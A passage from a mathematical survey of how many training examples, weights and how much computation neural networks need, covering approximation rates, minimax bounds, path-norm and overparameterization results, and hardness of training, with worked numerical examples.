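3. Replace each remaining wave by a subnetwork 21 units wide, which computes a polynomial approximation of the cosine. High frequencies would normally need large weights, so the subnetwork doubles its inputs repeatedly in successive layers instead.

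The error of each subnetwork shrinks so fast with depth that the number of weights needed per wave is only a power of log N, so the total number of weights is N times logarithmic factors.

Setting the squared approximation error S^(−1−2s/d) equal to the estimation error S/n gives S = n^(d/(2d+2s)), the same order as the number of waves in the lower bound. The table lists the sizes in Ma and Yang's theorem and their values for a million examples, 20 inputs and s = 1, with all constants set to 1.

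| Quantity | Order | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights, S | n^(d/(2d+2s)) · (log n)^((4s−d)/(2d+2s)) | 265 |
| Width, W | n^(d/(2d+2s)) · (log n)^(−5d/(2d+2s)) | 1.4 |
| Hidden layers, L | (log n)² | 191 |
| Largest weight | constant | 1 |

Nobody would train a network with 191 layers of one or two units. The theorem determines only how the sizes should grow with n.

With these sizes, the empirical risk minimiser, with its outputs clipped to [−1, 1], has an excess risk of order at most n^(−(d+2s)/(2d+2s)) (log n)^((7d+12s)/(2d+2s)) with high probability, for any distribution of inputs on the unit cube. Unbounded noise adds more logarithms. In the example, the logarithmic factor is about 13,400 and the whole bound is about 9.6, which is uninformative because always predicting 0 has an excess risk of at most 1. The bound falls below 1 only at about 1.4 billion examples.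 Barron's bound has a slightly worse exponent but a much smaller logarithmic factor. With C = 1 and the same convention for constants, it is 0.033 at a million examples.

The optimal exponent can also be written as

1/2 + s/(2d + 2s).

For Barron's original condition, s = 1, the second term is 1/(2d + 2). This vanishes as the number of inputs grows, so the best possible exponent approaches Barron's 1/2. With 20 inputs and a million examples, the extra 0.024 in the exponent improves the rate by a factor of only 1.4. Much smoother targets are easier to learn, with an exponent of 3/4 when s = d.

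Ma and Yang leave open whether very deep, narrow networks can approximate these targets with fewer weights. Even if they can, the order of the required sample size would not fall, because the lower bound applies to every method.

### The optimal rate for shallow networks

One hidden layer is enough to reach the optimal rate for a different class, the variation space of ReLU units. The sharp approximation rate for this space is m^(−1−3/d) in squared error. Balancing it against m/n gives a width of order n^(d/(2d+3)) and an excess risk of order

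n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)).

Yang and Zhou (2023), in *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLU^k neural networks*, proved that the empirical risk minimiser of this width reaches the rate up to a factor of (log n)⁴. A matching lower bound follows from the metric entropy of the space.

In *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, Parhi and Nowak had reached the same rate with weight decay, so the developer doesn't have to choose the width. They look for the best fit to the sample among all functions whose variation norm, leaving aside any linear part, is at most C. Some network with at most n − d − 1 hidden units, plus a linear function of the inputs, attains this best fit. Training a sufficiently wide network with the right strength of weight decay also finds such a solution if training reaches the global minimum. The error bound depends on n and the noise variance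 σ² only through n/σ², so cutting the noise variance to a quarter has the same effect on the bound as quadrupling the sample size.

Similar results hold for smooth targets. Yang and Zhou proved that one-hidden-layer ReLU networks reach Stone's optimal rate, up to logarithmic factors, for targets with fewer than (d + 3)/2 bounded derivatives (11.5 for d = 20 inputs). Earlier proofs covered only deeper networks. Targets with more than (d + 3)/2 bounded derivatives lie in the variation space.

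The table shows how much more data it takes to halve the excess risk at the optimal rates, ignoring logarithms. The last column covers linear methods, whose predictions are linear functions of the training responses. Examples include kernel methods, smoothing splines, and networks with fixed inner weights and outer weights fitted by least squares. Parhi and Nowak proved that on the variation space the worst-case excess risk of linear methods cannot fall faster than n^(−3/(d+3)).

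| Inputs, d | Spectral Barron class, s = 1 | ReLU variation space | ReLU variation space, linear methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.83 | 2.64 | 3.17 |
| 20 | 3.76 | 3.65 | 203 |
| 100 | 3.95 | 3.92 | about 2 × 10^10 |

The optimal multipliers stay below 4, while those for linear methods grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The variation space contains functions that vary sharply in a few directions or places and hardly at all elsewhere, and linear methods cannot adapt to this. Parhi and Nowak illustrated the difference in two dimensions. A thin-plate spline (a kernel method) and a ReLU network both fit a sum of three Gaussian bumps well, but only the network fit a triangular wave in a random direction well. They tuned both methods by hand and compared the results by eye, so the experiment shows the effect but does not measure the rates.

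Barron's exponent was already known in the 1990s to be close to optimal. Klusowski and Barron (2016), in *Risk Bounds for High-dimensional Ridge Function Combinations Including Neural Networks*, quote an earlier result that the best exponent for the variation space of step units is between 0.512 and 0.524 for 20 inputs. Siegel and Xu's sharp estimate of the metric entropy later implied that it is 0.512.

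All these optimal exponents apply as n grows with d fixed, and the constants can depend on d. Klusowski and Barron proved a bound that has log d in place of d but an exponent of only 1/3 in n. This bound is smaller than the usual one when d exceeds the cube root of n. The lower bounds also don't imply that the worked example needs three million examples, because their constants are not known to match Barron's.

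### The theory-to-practice gap

A Barron condition limits the target directly. Many approximation theorems show something weaker, that small networks can come close to the target. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, proved that for ReLU networks this does not mean that about as many examples as weights are enough to find such a network. For polynomials, about as many noiseless samples as coefficients are enough when the target is smooth.

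The target can be any function that, for every S, some network with S nonzero weights matches to within S^(−α) at all inputs. The method may choose its n sample points freely, receives the exact value of the target at each one, and may use any algorithm and unlimited computing time. Finding the best network can also be computationally hard, which is a separate obstacle.

The proof relies on narrow spikes. Among n points in a d-dimensional cube there is always an empty region with a width of about n^(−1/d). A spike that fits into this region has the value zero at every sample point, so no method can distinguish it from the zero function. The remaining question is how tall the spike can be. Two conditions limit its height:

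- **Slope:** with S weights of size at most 1 and L layers, counting the output layer, a ReLU network can reach a slope of order S^γ, where γ is L/2 rounded down. The height is at most this slope times the width n^(−1/d).
- **Membership in the class:** smaller networks must also approximate the spike well, so its height can be at most of order S^(−α).

Setting the two limits equal gives a spike with a height of order

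n^(−(1/d)·α/(α+γ)).

This is also the best possible rate for the largest error over all inputs, called the error in the uniform norm. The exponent never exceeds 1/d, however large α is.

With 20 inputs, three layers and α = 2, γ is 1 and the exponent is 1/30. Halving the largest error then takes 1.4 times as many weights but about a billion times as many samples. Extra layers widen this gap because they allow steeper spikes. If the depth is unlimited, the worst-case error does not fall at the rate of any power of n. Grohs and Voigtlaender note that weight decay does not help.

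The gap is much smaller for the root-mean-square error, because a spike that fills about 1/n of the cube adds little to the average. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, proved that the exponent of this error cannot exceed 1/2 + 1/d, so the squared error can fall no faster than n^(−1−2/d). With 20 inputs and α = 2, cutting the squared error by a factor of 100 takes about 3.2 times as many weights and at least 66 times as many samples. The paper also extends the result to networks that map functions to functions, such as those that approximate the solutions of differential equations. There the exponent is at most 1/2 for the root-mean-square error and zero for the largest error.

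For regression with noisy responses, the limit on the mean squared error hardly matters. Estimating even a single constant from n noisy responses gives a squared error of order 1/n, and for large α the limit for noiseless samples decreases only slightly faster than that. The gap matters most when the samples are exact, as in scientific computing, or when the predictions must be accurate at every input.

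### How a Barron condition removes the gap

A limit on the Barron norm, which is the integral that defines the spectral Barron class, closes the gap for the root-mean-square error. Voigtlaender (2022), in *L^p sampling numbers for the Fourier-analytic Barron space*, proved that with n noiseless samples the best possible root-mean-square error is of order

n^(−1/2−s/d),

up to logarithms. This is the same power that a sum of n waves achieves, so here a sample point is worth about as much as a wave. The condition helps because narrow spikes contain a lot of high frequencies. A spike with a width of n^(−1/d) can have a height of only about n^(−s/d) without leaving the class.

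The recovery method in Voigtlaender's proof divides the cube into boxes, approximates the target in each box by a sum of a few waves, and finds these waves with a compressed sensing technique that favours sums with few terms. The method does not use a neural network. Linear methods cannot reach this rate, and they suffer from the curse of dimensionality. The proof assumes that the sample points can be chosen, and Voigtlaender left open whether random points would do as well. The constants may also depend strongly on d, so the rate might take effect only for very large samples.

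Comparing this result with Ma and Yang's shows how much noise increases the number of samples needed. For s = 1 and 20 inputs, the squared error falls like n^(−1.1) without noise and like n^(−0.524) with it, so halving the error takes 1.9 times as many samples without noise and 3.8 times as many with it. Without noise, n samples determine about n waves, up to logarithms, but with noise each extra wave adds about 1/n to the estimation error, so a million examples support only about 700 waves.

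In the uniform norm, the gap remains even for Barron functions. Voigtlaender proved that the largest error falls only as fast as n^(−s/d), up to a constant, because the class still contains the spikes of height n^(−s/d). For s = 1 and 20 inputs, halving the error takes about a million times as many samples, whereas a sum of waves needs only 3.5 times as many terms. To avoid this, s would have to grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

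## What if the network has more parameters than examples?

Barron's estimation term is roughly the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, so his bound is uninformative for a network with more parameters than examples. Many such networks still predict well. E, Ma and Wu (2018), in *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Two-layer Neural Networks*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU units on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Each image has 784 pixels, so the network has about 7.9 million weights, or 130 for every image. It correctly classified every training image and 98.8% of the test images. The estimation term for this network, (md/n) log n, is about 1,400, while the squared error of a clipped prediction is at most 1.

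The number of parameters cannot explain this result. As Madhow and Wang recall, Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that large networks can fit even randomly assigned labels. The same class of networks therefore contains some that fit the sample perfectly but predict poorly on new data. An explanation has to identify another property that separates good fits from bad ones, and the main candidate is the size of the weights.

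### Double descent

In the textbook picture, the risk first falls and then rises as a model grows. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues trained one-hidden-layer networks of increasing width on 4,000 images of digits with ten outputs per image, which makes 40,000 numbers to fit. The test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, where the networks first became able to fit all the numbers, and fell again as the networks became wider. They called this pattern double descent.

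A calculation for linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose the P features are independent standard normal variables and the noise has variance 1. If P is less than n, least squares has one solution, and noise adds P/(n − P − 1) to its average excess risk. If P is greater than n, infinitely many solutions fit the sample exactly. Noise adds n/(P − n − 1) to the average excess risk of the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. With 100 examples, noise adds 1.0 for 50 features, 24 for 95, 25 for 105 and 0.11 for 1,000.

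Near the peak there is little or no choice of solution, and fitting the noise takes huge coefficients. With 1,000 features there are many exact fits, and the one with the smallest coefficients spreads the noise thinly over all the features. This fit also loses part of the signal, on average a share 1 − n/P of the squared size of the true coefficients, so the second descent does not always reach a lower error than the first. But fitting the noise exactly does little harm as long as the coefficients stay small.

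### A bound in which extra width is free

E, Ma and Wu measure the size of a network's weights by its path norm. For each hidden unit, they add up the absolute values of the inner weights, including the offset, and multiply the sum by the absolute value of the outer weight. The path norm is the total over all units. *Shallow ReLU^s Networks in L^p-Type and Sobolev Spaces* (2026) describes this quantity as the finite-width counterpart of the variation norm.

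A path norm of at most Q limits the Rademacher complexity, because such a network matches random signs at most Q times as well as the best single unit whose inner weights have absolute values that add up to 1. Applying the ReLU raises the match by a factor of at most 2. Before the ReLU, the unit computes a weighted average of the inputs, some with their signs flipped, and an average cannot match better than the best single input. One input matches n random signs to within about 1/√n, and the best of d inputs reaches about (2 log(2d)/n)^(1/2). The Rademacher complexity is therefore at most

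2Q · (2 log(2d)/n)^(1/2).

For the digit images this is 0.031·Q, whether the network has ten units or 10,000.

The approximation half of the argument shows that some network has both a small error and a small path norm. Write the target as an average of units, each with inner weights whose absolute values sum to 1, and let γ be the smallest possible root-mean-square outer weight in such an average. Then draw m units at random, as in Barron's sampling argument. The expected squared error is at most γ²/m and the expected path norm is at most γ. At least two thirds of the draws have an error below 3γ²/m, and at least half have a path norm below 2γ. These shares add up to more than 1, so some draw has both properties, and the bound on its path norm does not grow with the width m.

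E and colleagues choose the network that minimises the average training loss plus λ times the path norm, with λ at least 4(2 log(2d)/n)^(1/2). At this strength, the penalty is at least as large as the main part of the possible gap between training loss and risk. The risk of the chosen network is then at most its penalised training loss, up to small terms. The chosen network minimises that quantity, so the network from the sampling argument cannot have a lower one. With high probability, the excess risk is at most a constant times

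γ²/m + γ · ((log d)/n)^(1/2),

plus a term of order ((log n)/n)^(1/2). Unbounded noise adds further factors of log n. The width appears only in the first term, so a wider network never worsens the guarantee. The number of inputs appears only through its logarithm.

However, the norm γ is often much larger than Barron's C_f. In the earlier worked example, with the target 0.5 + 0.5·cos(10x₁) and 20 inputs, C_f is 5. But γ is at least 65, because ReLU units have to supply every change in the target's slope, and these changes add up to about 65 between −1 and 1. With constants of 1, an excess risk of 0.1 then requires at least 1.3 million examples and a very wide network, compared with Barron's three million examples and 500 units. The proof's own constants multiply the estimation term by about 45, which raises the number of examples about 2,000-fold.

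E and colleagues tested how risk depends on input dimension, using a very simple target, a single ReLU unit. The risk of the trained networks fell with sample size n like n^(−1.18) in 10 dimensions, n^(−1.23) in 100 and n^(−1.02) in 1,000. The risk of kernel ridge regression, a linear method, fell like n^(−0.50), n^(−0.35) and n^(−0.14).

### When the inputs outnumber the examples

An earlier bound for this case is the one by Klusowski and Barron that contains log d instead of d. Let v be the Barron constant with |ω|² in place of |ω|, which is the version that suits ReLU units. The excess risk is then at most of order

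(v⁴ · (log d)/n)^(1/3).

The exponent 1/3 comes from sampling twice. The first sample picks m units, which leaves a squared error of order v²/m. The second replaces each unit's d inner weights with the average of k random draws, each of which picks one input with probability proportional to its weight. This adds an error of order v²/k. Each unit is now specified by k inputs, so the logarithm of the number of candidate networks is about mk log d instead of md log n. With k = m, the bound is v²/m + m²(log d)/n, and choosing m to minimize this bound gives the formula above.

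If we ignore logarithms, this bound drops below Barron's once the number of inputs exceeds the cube root of n, which is 100 for a million examples. The table uses the same sample size but includes the logarithms, and it sets all norms and constants to 1.

| Inputs, d | Barron, ((d log n)/n)^(1/2) | Klusowski and Barron, ((log d)/n)^(1/3) | E and colleagues, ((log d)/n)^(1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.017 | 0.014 | 0.0017 |
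| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.019 | 0.0026 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.7 | 0.024 | 0.0037 |

The exponent in Klusowski and Barron's risk bound depends on the activation and on the set of networks searched. For ReLU units, it is 1/3 if the search covers a finite grid of networks, and 1/4 if it covers all weights and the responses are noisy. For smoother units, such as the squared ReLU, it is 2/5 on a grid and 1/3 over all weights.

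### Deep networks as collections of paths

*Approximation and Estimation for High-Dimensional Deep Learning Networks* (Barron and Klusowski, 2018) extends the sampling idea to any number of layers. A path starts at an input, passes through one unit in each hidden layer and ends at the output. Its weight is the product of the weights along it. The variation V is the sum of the absolute values of all path weights. For one hidden layer, V is the path norm.

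Rescaling the ReLU units one at a time turns the network into V times a network in which the weights into each unit add up to 1, without changing the function it computes. A duplicate of each unit with the opposite sign handles negative weights. The normalised weights are probabilities, so they define a random walk from the output back to an input, one layer at a time.

Draw M such walks and count how often they use each link. The counts define a much sparser network, in which the weight of a link into a unit is the share of the walks through that unit that use the link. Each layer contributes a root-mean-square error of order v/√M, so L layers contribute at most Lv/√M. Here v combines V with the path weights of the network's parts and is at least as large as V. If every layer has d inputs, there are at most d^(LM) ways to draw the walks, so the logarithm of the number of sparse networks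 is at most LM log d. Balancing L²v²/M against (LM log d)/n gives an excess risk of order

v · ((L³ log d)/n)^(1/2).

Suppose v and the constants are 1, the network has ten layers, and each layer has a million inputs. This network can have nine trillion weights, but it needs only about 1.4 million examples for an excess risk of 0.1. The number of examples needed grows with the square of v, so for v = 10 it is 140 million.

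Barron and Klusowski also proved a lower bound for one hidden layer. If d is large enough compared with n, no method's worst-case excess risk can fall faster than ((log d)/n)^(1/2), apart from factors that depend on v and the noise. Their proof applies Fano's inequality to sums of sine waves, as in the lower bound for the spectral Barron class. The waves all have low whole-number frequencies, but with many inputs there are still very many of them, because each can involve a different small set of inputs. The construction carries over to deep networks because applying the ReLU twice is the same as applying it once. It shows that the exponent 1/2 and the factor log d are necessary, but not that the factor L³ is.

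Most of that factor turned out to be unnecessary. Barron and Klusowski (2019), in *Complexity, Statistical Risk, and Metric Entropy of Deep Nets*, obtained a bound of order

V · ((L + log d)/n)^(1/2).

In the example with ten layers and a million inputs per layer, about 2,400 examples are then enough, rather than 1.4 million. The proof starts with 2d functions, the d inputs and their negatives. Each layer takes weighted averages, applies the ReLU and allows either sign. Averaging does not improve a class's best match to random signs, and allowing either sign at most doubles a suitable exponential measure of the match. After L layers, the networks match random signs about as well as a list of 2^L · 2d functions of size V, and the logarithm of the list's length is L log 2 + log(2d).

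### Norms of products and products of norms

Many bounds for deep networks, including a well-known one that Bartlett and colleagues published in 2017, multiply one norm per layer. The product can grow exponentially with depth even when the network does nothing extreme. Barron and Klusowski give a family of examples, one of which has the weight matrix

(0.5, 0.25)
(1, 0.5)

in every middle layer. This matrix lengthens the vector (2, 1) by a quarter and turns it into the direction (1, 2). It leaves vectors in that direction unchanged, so applying it 50 times has the same effect as applying it once. The variation V stays at 2.25 however deep the network is. The product of 50 layer norms of 1.25, however, is about 70,000. Since the required number of examples grows with the square of the norm, a bound with that product asks for roughly a billion times as much data.

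A product of norms allows for the worst case, in which every layer stretches the direction that the previous layer produced, whereas V measures the combined effect of the layers. V needs adjusting for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, because the paths that carry the input unchanged also count toward it. Barron and Klusowski therefore leave out the heaviest link into each unit. *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Residual Networks* (2019) instead uses a path norm that gives more weight to paths through more nonlinear units, and so extends the bound of E and colleagues to deep residual networks.

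### Training with a single pass through the data

The error can also be kept from growing with the number of parameters without a penalty. *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies a linear model with P parameters, which stands in for a network of adjustable size. The features vary independently in infinitely many directions, with variance i^(−a) in the i-th direction for some a > 1, but the model receives only P random combinations of them. Stochastic gradient descent trains the model on each example once, adjusting the parameters slightly after each.

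Up to logarithms, the excess risk is of order

P^(−(a−1)) + n^(−(a−1)/a).

The first term is the approximation error. The second is the bias that remains because training takes only n steps. Lin and colleagues also calculated the variance, the part of the error that usually grows with model size, and found that it is of order

min(P, n^(1/a))/n.

The variance term stops growing once the number of parameters P reaches n^(1/a). Training for n steps has almost no effect along directions in which the data's variance is below about 1/n, and only n^(1/a) directions have a larger variance. With a = 2 and a million examples, the variance term is of order 0.001 for any model with more than 1,000 parameters. The usual ratio P/n would give 0.1 for a model with 100,000 parameters.

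Lin and colleagues describe the variance as nearly unobservable. By their formulas, it is of the same order as the bias when P is large and the initial step size is fixed, so it can change the constant but not the rate. In simulations with a = 2, they fitted the risk as a sum of powers of P and n and got exponents of 1.07 and 0.49, close to the predicted 1 and 0.5. They conjecture that the same effect explains why the fitted laws for language models contain no term that grows with model size. The theorem covers only linear models with normally distributed features and randomly drawn true coefficients.

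### How large are the norms in practice?

A norm-based bound is useful only if the norms are small, and in networks trained without a penalty they are often very large. E and colleagues cite calculations for real one-hidden-layer networks whose best bounds were still of order 100,000. They then trained networks with 10,000 units, with and without the path-norm penalty, on the digit images and on photographs from two categories. The table gives the path norm divided by √n, which bounds the gap between training loss and risk up to a factor that depends on d.

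| Data and training examples | Test accuracy, no penalty | Path norm/√n, no penalty | Test accuracy, penalty | Path norm/√n, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10,000 | 84.5% | 58 | 86.9% | 0.14 |
| Photographs, 100 | 70.5% | 507 | 72.0% | 0.43 |
| Digits, 60,000 | 98.8% | 58 | 97.8% | 0.27 |
| Digits, 100 | 78.7% | 162 | 74.9% | 0.41 |

The penalty reduced the norm by a factor of several hundred and raised or lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points. This supports the idea that good networks with small norms exist and that training with a penalty can find them. But the omitted factor, 4(2 log(2d))^(1/2), is about 15 for the digits and 17 for the photographs. Including it makes the bounds for the two larger samples about 4 and 2, although the loss cannot exceed 0.5. The penalty was also only a tenth as strong as the theorem requires.

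E and colleagues found that without a penalty the path norm grew with the width, which made the bound worse, even though wider networks often predict better. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) concludes that norm-based bounds are generally vacuous and sometimes correlate negatively with how well networks predict. Other bounds cannot be computed because they contain unknown constants. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) makes the same criticism and adds that these bounds require the norms of the trained weights, which nobody can yet calculate in advance.

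E and colleagues propose using a bound that depends on the norm of the target, which is fixed before training, and penalising the norm of the network. This works only for targets with a small norm. In *A Priori Estimates for Classification Problems Using Neural Networks*, E and Wojtowytsch (2020) extended the approach to classifiers and worked out how large the norm can be. If a flat gap of width δ separates the two classes, a function with a norm of 2/δ is enough. For two classes on concentric spheres, the norm grows only like √d. Arbitrary labels can require a much larger norm. Suppose that each of 20 inputs can be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3^20 possible points. If functions with a norm of at most Q could produce every labelling of these points, they could match random signs perfectly, which counts as a score of 1. Their average score is at most Q/√(3^20), so some labelling needs a norm of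 at least √(3^20) = 59,049.

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, replace each unit's inner weights in the path norm with the change in those weights during training, because training often moves them only a short distance from their random starting values. For example, if a network has 10,000 units, each with inner weights of length 1 and an outer weight of 0.01, the ordinary path norm, computed with the lengths of the inner weights, is 100. If training moves all the inner weights, taken together as a single vector, by a distance of 5, the new path norm is at most 5.

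Lei and Xie's bound also contains a term for the units' outputs before training. Apart from that term and the norm, the bound depends on the width only through a logarithm, and a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity matches it up to a constant factor. In their experiments, the bound stayed below 1 even for networks with far more parameters than examples. This improves on values in the thousands, but staying below 1 is a modest standard because a classifier's error rate never exceeds 1.

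### Random weights that fit the data

Madhow and Wang study a learner that picks weights at random from those that fit the sample, without a norm penalty or a clever optimiser. They argue that it predicts well by comparing how many of the fitting weight settings do well on new data with how many do badly.

If a small network with width w and depth l computes the target almost exactly, a larger network with width W and depth L can contain a copy of it. In each layer, the copy needs w units with nearly the right incoming weights, including weights near zero from units outside the copy. This restricts about wW weights per layer, or wWL in total, and leaves the incoming weights of all the other units free. If each restricted weight may lie anywhere in a fraction 1/q of its range, at least a fraction q^(−wWL) of all weight settings contains a copy.

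A setting that is wrong on a share ε of inputs fits n random examples with probability at most e^(−nε). The copies therefore greatly outnumber the bad settings that fit the sample once ε is well above wWL(log q)/n. In Madhow and Wang's theorem, log q is proportional to l because errors can grow from layer to layer, so the rate is wlWL/n. Suppose the small network has 10 units in each of 2 layers and the large one has 1,000 units in each of 5 layers. The large network then has about four million weights, but with a million examples the rate is 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

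For targets in the ReLU variation space, Madhow and Wang choose a narrow network whose depth grows with the required precision. At a fixed width above 2d + 3, the squared error is of order n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)), up to logarithms. The exponent matches the minimax rate for noisy data, but their result assumes noiseless data.

They also allow some wrong labels, which the learner must fit like the rest. If k labels are wrong, the rate rises by Wlk/n. In the example, 100 wrong labels in a million raise it from 0.1 to 0.3. With 1,000 wrong labels, it exceeds 2 and guarantees nothing.

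## Can training find the network that the bounds assume?

Most of the sample requirements so far hold for the empirical risk minimiser, the network that fits the sample best. Developers don't compute this network, but start from random weights and adjust them step by step until the training error stops falling. They can't try every network, because even for 100 units and 20 inputs, the number of networks in the grid from Barron's proof has about 8,900 digits. McDonald (2025), in *Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling*, therefore treats computation as a third requirement beside approximation and estimation, and notes that a method that meets all three is hard to find.

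### What an imperfect fit adds to the bound

Suppose training stops at a network whose training error, including any penalty, is Δ above the minimum. Barron's proof uses the minimum in only one place, where it replaces the estimator's penalised error with that of the best candidate. This step now costs an extra Δ, and the final division by 1 − α enlarges it:

average excess risk ≤ γ · R_n + Δ/(1 − α).

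With λ = 3, α is 3/7, so the optimisation error adds at most 1.75Δ. Klusowski and Barron give a bound of the same form for networks whose weights are not restricted to a grid.

More data does not shrink Δ. In the worked example with C = 5, 20 inputs and all constants set to 1, reaching an excess risk of 0.1 takes 3 million examples if training is perfect. If training leaves a gap of Δ = 0.05, the other terms can add up to at most 0.05, which takes 13 million examples, and if the gap is 0.1, no number of examples is enough.

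The developer usually cannot measure Δ, because the training error is known but its minimum is not. An exception is an unpenalised network that fits every example exactly, which must have Δ = 0. Exact fits tend to occur with very wide networks, for which Barron's estimation term is uninformative.

### When no efficient algorithm can find a good fit

Fitting even a single neuron optimally is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every data set unless P = NP. Such results often concern nearly perfect fits. In *Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling*, McDonald and Barron (2024) cite a theorem by Vu that no efficient algorithm for step units can always get the average squared training error below a constant times (md)^(−3/2). With m = 500 units and d = 20 inputs, that is a constant times one millionth. Barron's approximation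 term is of order 1/m, and McDonald and Barron note that Vu's theorem does not rule out reaching that level efficiently when there is no noise.

A stronger obstacle comes from a target with a single hidden direction. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, study labels of the form

cos(2πγ · (w·x)) + error,

where the d inputs are independent standard normal numbers, w is an unknown vector of length 1, and an adversary chooses each error, up to a size β. Their theorem covers frequencies γ of at least 2√d. On a ball, the Barron constant of this cosine is 2πγ, which at γ = 2√d is about 126 for 100 inputs. Nearly all inputs lie within 2√d of the origin, so the product rC_f in Barron's approximation theorem is about 8πd and grows only in proportion to d. A good network also exists. With 100 inputs, w·x rarely leaves the range from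 −4 to 4, where the cosine completes 160 cycles, and ten ReLU units per cycle follow it to within about 0.05.

In principle, w can be identified from few examples. Song and colleagues lay a fine grid over all directions and score each direction by the number of examples consistent with it. Wrong directions are consistent with only some of the examples, while the true one is consistent with all of them. As in Barron's argument about lists, the number of examples needed is therefore proportional to the logarithm of the number of directions, which is of order d·log(γ/β). For 100 inputs, γ = 20 and errors of at most 0.0001, their algorithm uses about 54,000 examples, but it has to score about 10^365 directions.

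They proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the cosine neuron if a standard assumption in cryptography holds. The assumption is that even quantum computers cannot efficiently approximate the shortest vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The proof uses a problem called continuous learning with errors, where the task is to tell two kinds of data apart. Each example consists of x and a number z. In one kind of data, z is γ(w·x) plus a little noise, with the whole-number part removed. In the other, z is completely random. Adding a whole number to z doesn't change cos(2πz), so replacing z with cos(2πz) turns the first kind of data into examples of the cosine neuron. An efficient learner would predict these better than a constant does, which is impossible for the random kind, so it could be used to tell the two apart. Bruna and colleagues had shown that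 an efficient way to do this would make the lattice assumption false.

The result applies to every algorithm, including those that return something other than a neural network, and it rules out beating the best constant by even a polynomially small margin. The result requires noise, though. When the errors are smaller than about exp(−d³), Song and colleagues recover w in polynomial time from only d + 1 examples. The arccosine of a label gives γ(w·x) up to a sign and a whole number. Any d + 1 input vectors satisfy a linear relation, which ties the unknown signs and whole numbers together, and the LLL lattice algorithm finds them. When d = 20, the labels would have to be accurate to about 3,500 decimal places, so this method can't be used on measured data.

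The frequency of the hard cosines grows with the number of inputs, so the theorem does not cover functions whose Barron constant stays fixed as d increases, such as cos(10x₁) in the worked example.

### Slow training in high dimension

An algorithm that always makes progress can still be too slow. Wojtowytsch and E (2020), in *Can Shallow Neural Networks Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, analysed gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. Their networks have one hidden layer and output the average of the units instead of the sum, so that the inner weights can move far during training. They proved that for some target with a slope of at most 1, the risk does not fall at any rate faster than

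t^(−4/(d−2)),

where t is the training time. This holds for every width, and even if the developer has unlimited data.

The proof combines two facts. First, the weights cannot grow quickly, because how fast they move is limited by how fast the risk falls. Their average squared size, which bounds the network's path norm up to a factor depending on d, therefore grows more slowly than t. Second, some functions with bounded slope are so far from the ReLU variation space that any network with path norm Q has a squared error of order at least Q^(−4/(d−2)) for arbitrarily large Q. At the slowest rate the theorem allows, halving the risk takes 23 times as long with 20 inputs and about 24 million times as long with 100.

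These targets lie outside the variation space, so the norm-based bounds do not guarantee that a small sample is enough for them either. Wojtowytsch and E ran simulations with networks of 1,500 units trained on 20,000 examples. One target was the difference between an input's distances to two fixed points, which is in the space, and its risk fell roughly like t^(−1.5) or faster in every dimension they tried. For a single unit, which is also in the space, the risk fell at about t^(−2) in a separate run with 10,000 examples, largely regardless of dimension. Training on a target built from the largest coordinate of the input, which is not in the space, became slower as the dimension rose. With 4,000 examples in dimension 250, the training error on this target fell quickly while the risk rose.

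The simulations suggest that a target with a small norm can be easy to train on as well as to estimate. But they cover only two such targets, and the cosine neuron suggests that training may be hard when the norm grows with the dimension.

### Fitting one unit at a time

The greedy construction that Barron adopted from Jones can also be used to fit a network to data. In each round, Klusowski and Barron look for a unit that correlates strongly with the residuals, which are the responses minus the current predictions. They then choose its outer weight and how much to shrink the current network so as to minimise the penalised training error. For 500 units and 20 inputs, this replaces one search over more than 10,000 weights with 500 searches over about 20 weights each.

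Each search may be sloppy. If every new unit has at least 1/c of the largest possible correlation with the residuals, then after m rounds the penalised training error is at most that of any competing function f, with two allowances. The penalty for f is computed as if its variation norm v were c times larger, and there is an extra term of at most

4(c²v² + 2(c + 1)v·y)/m,

where y is the root-mean-square response. This term is the optimisation error, and the number of rounds controls it. With v and y equal to 1, it is 20/m for perfect searches and 40/m for searches that find only half the best correlation. Klusowski and Barron let m grow to between √n and n, which makes the term negligible.

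The difficulty is now in the search for each unit, where local optima can trap an algorithm. Under the lattice assumption, no polynomial-time search succeeds for every direction w of the cosine neuron. In the first round, the residuals are the labels themselves. The target is v times a weighted average of units, so some unit has a correlation with the target of at least the target's mean square divided by v. Since v grows only polynomially with d, a search that came within any polynomial factor of the best unit would find one that predicts better than a constant. The lattice assumption implies that no polynomial-time search can do this for every w.

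### Tensor methods for a known input distribution

Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar (2015), in *Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity*, avoid the search by assuming that the developer knows the probability density of the inputs, for example because the developer designed the experiment and chose them. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Average the responses multiplied by the third-order score of each input, a d × d × d array (a tensor) calculated from the third derivatives of the density. Integration by parts shows that this average estimates the mean third derivative of the target. For a network, it is a weighted sum with one term per hidden unit, and each term depends only on the direction of that unit's inner weights.
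2. Decompose the array into these terms, which gives the directions. A matrix of second derivatives would not be enough, because its decomposition is not unique unless the directions are at right angles.
3. Estimate the offsets with a Fourier method and the outer weights with linear regression.

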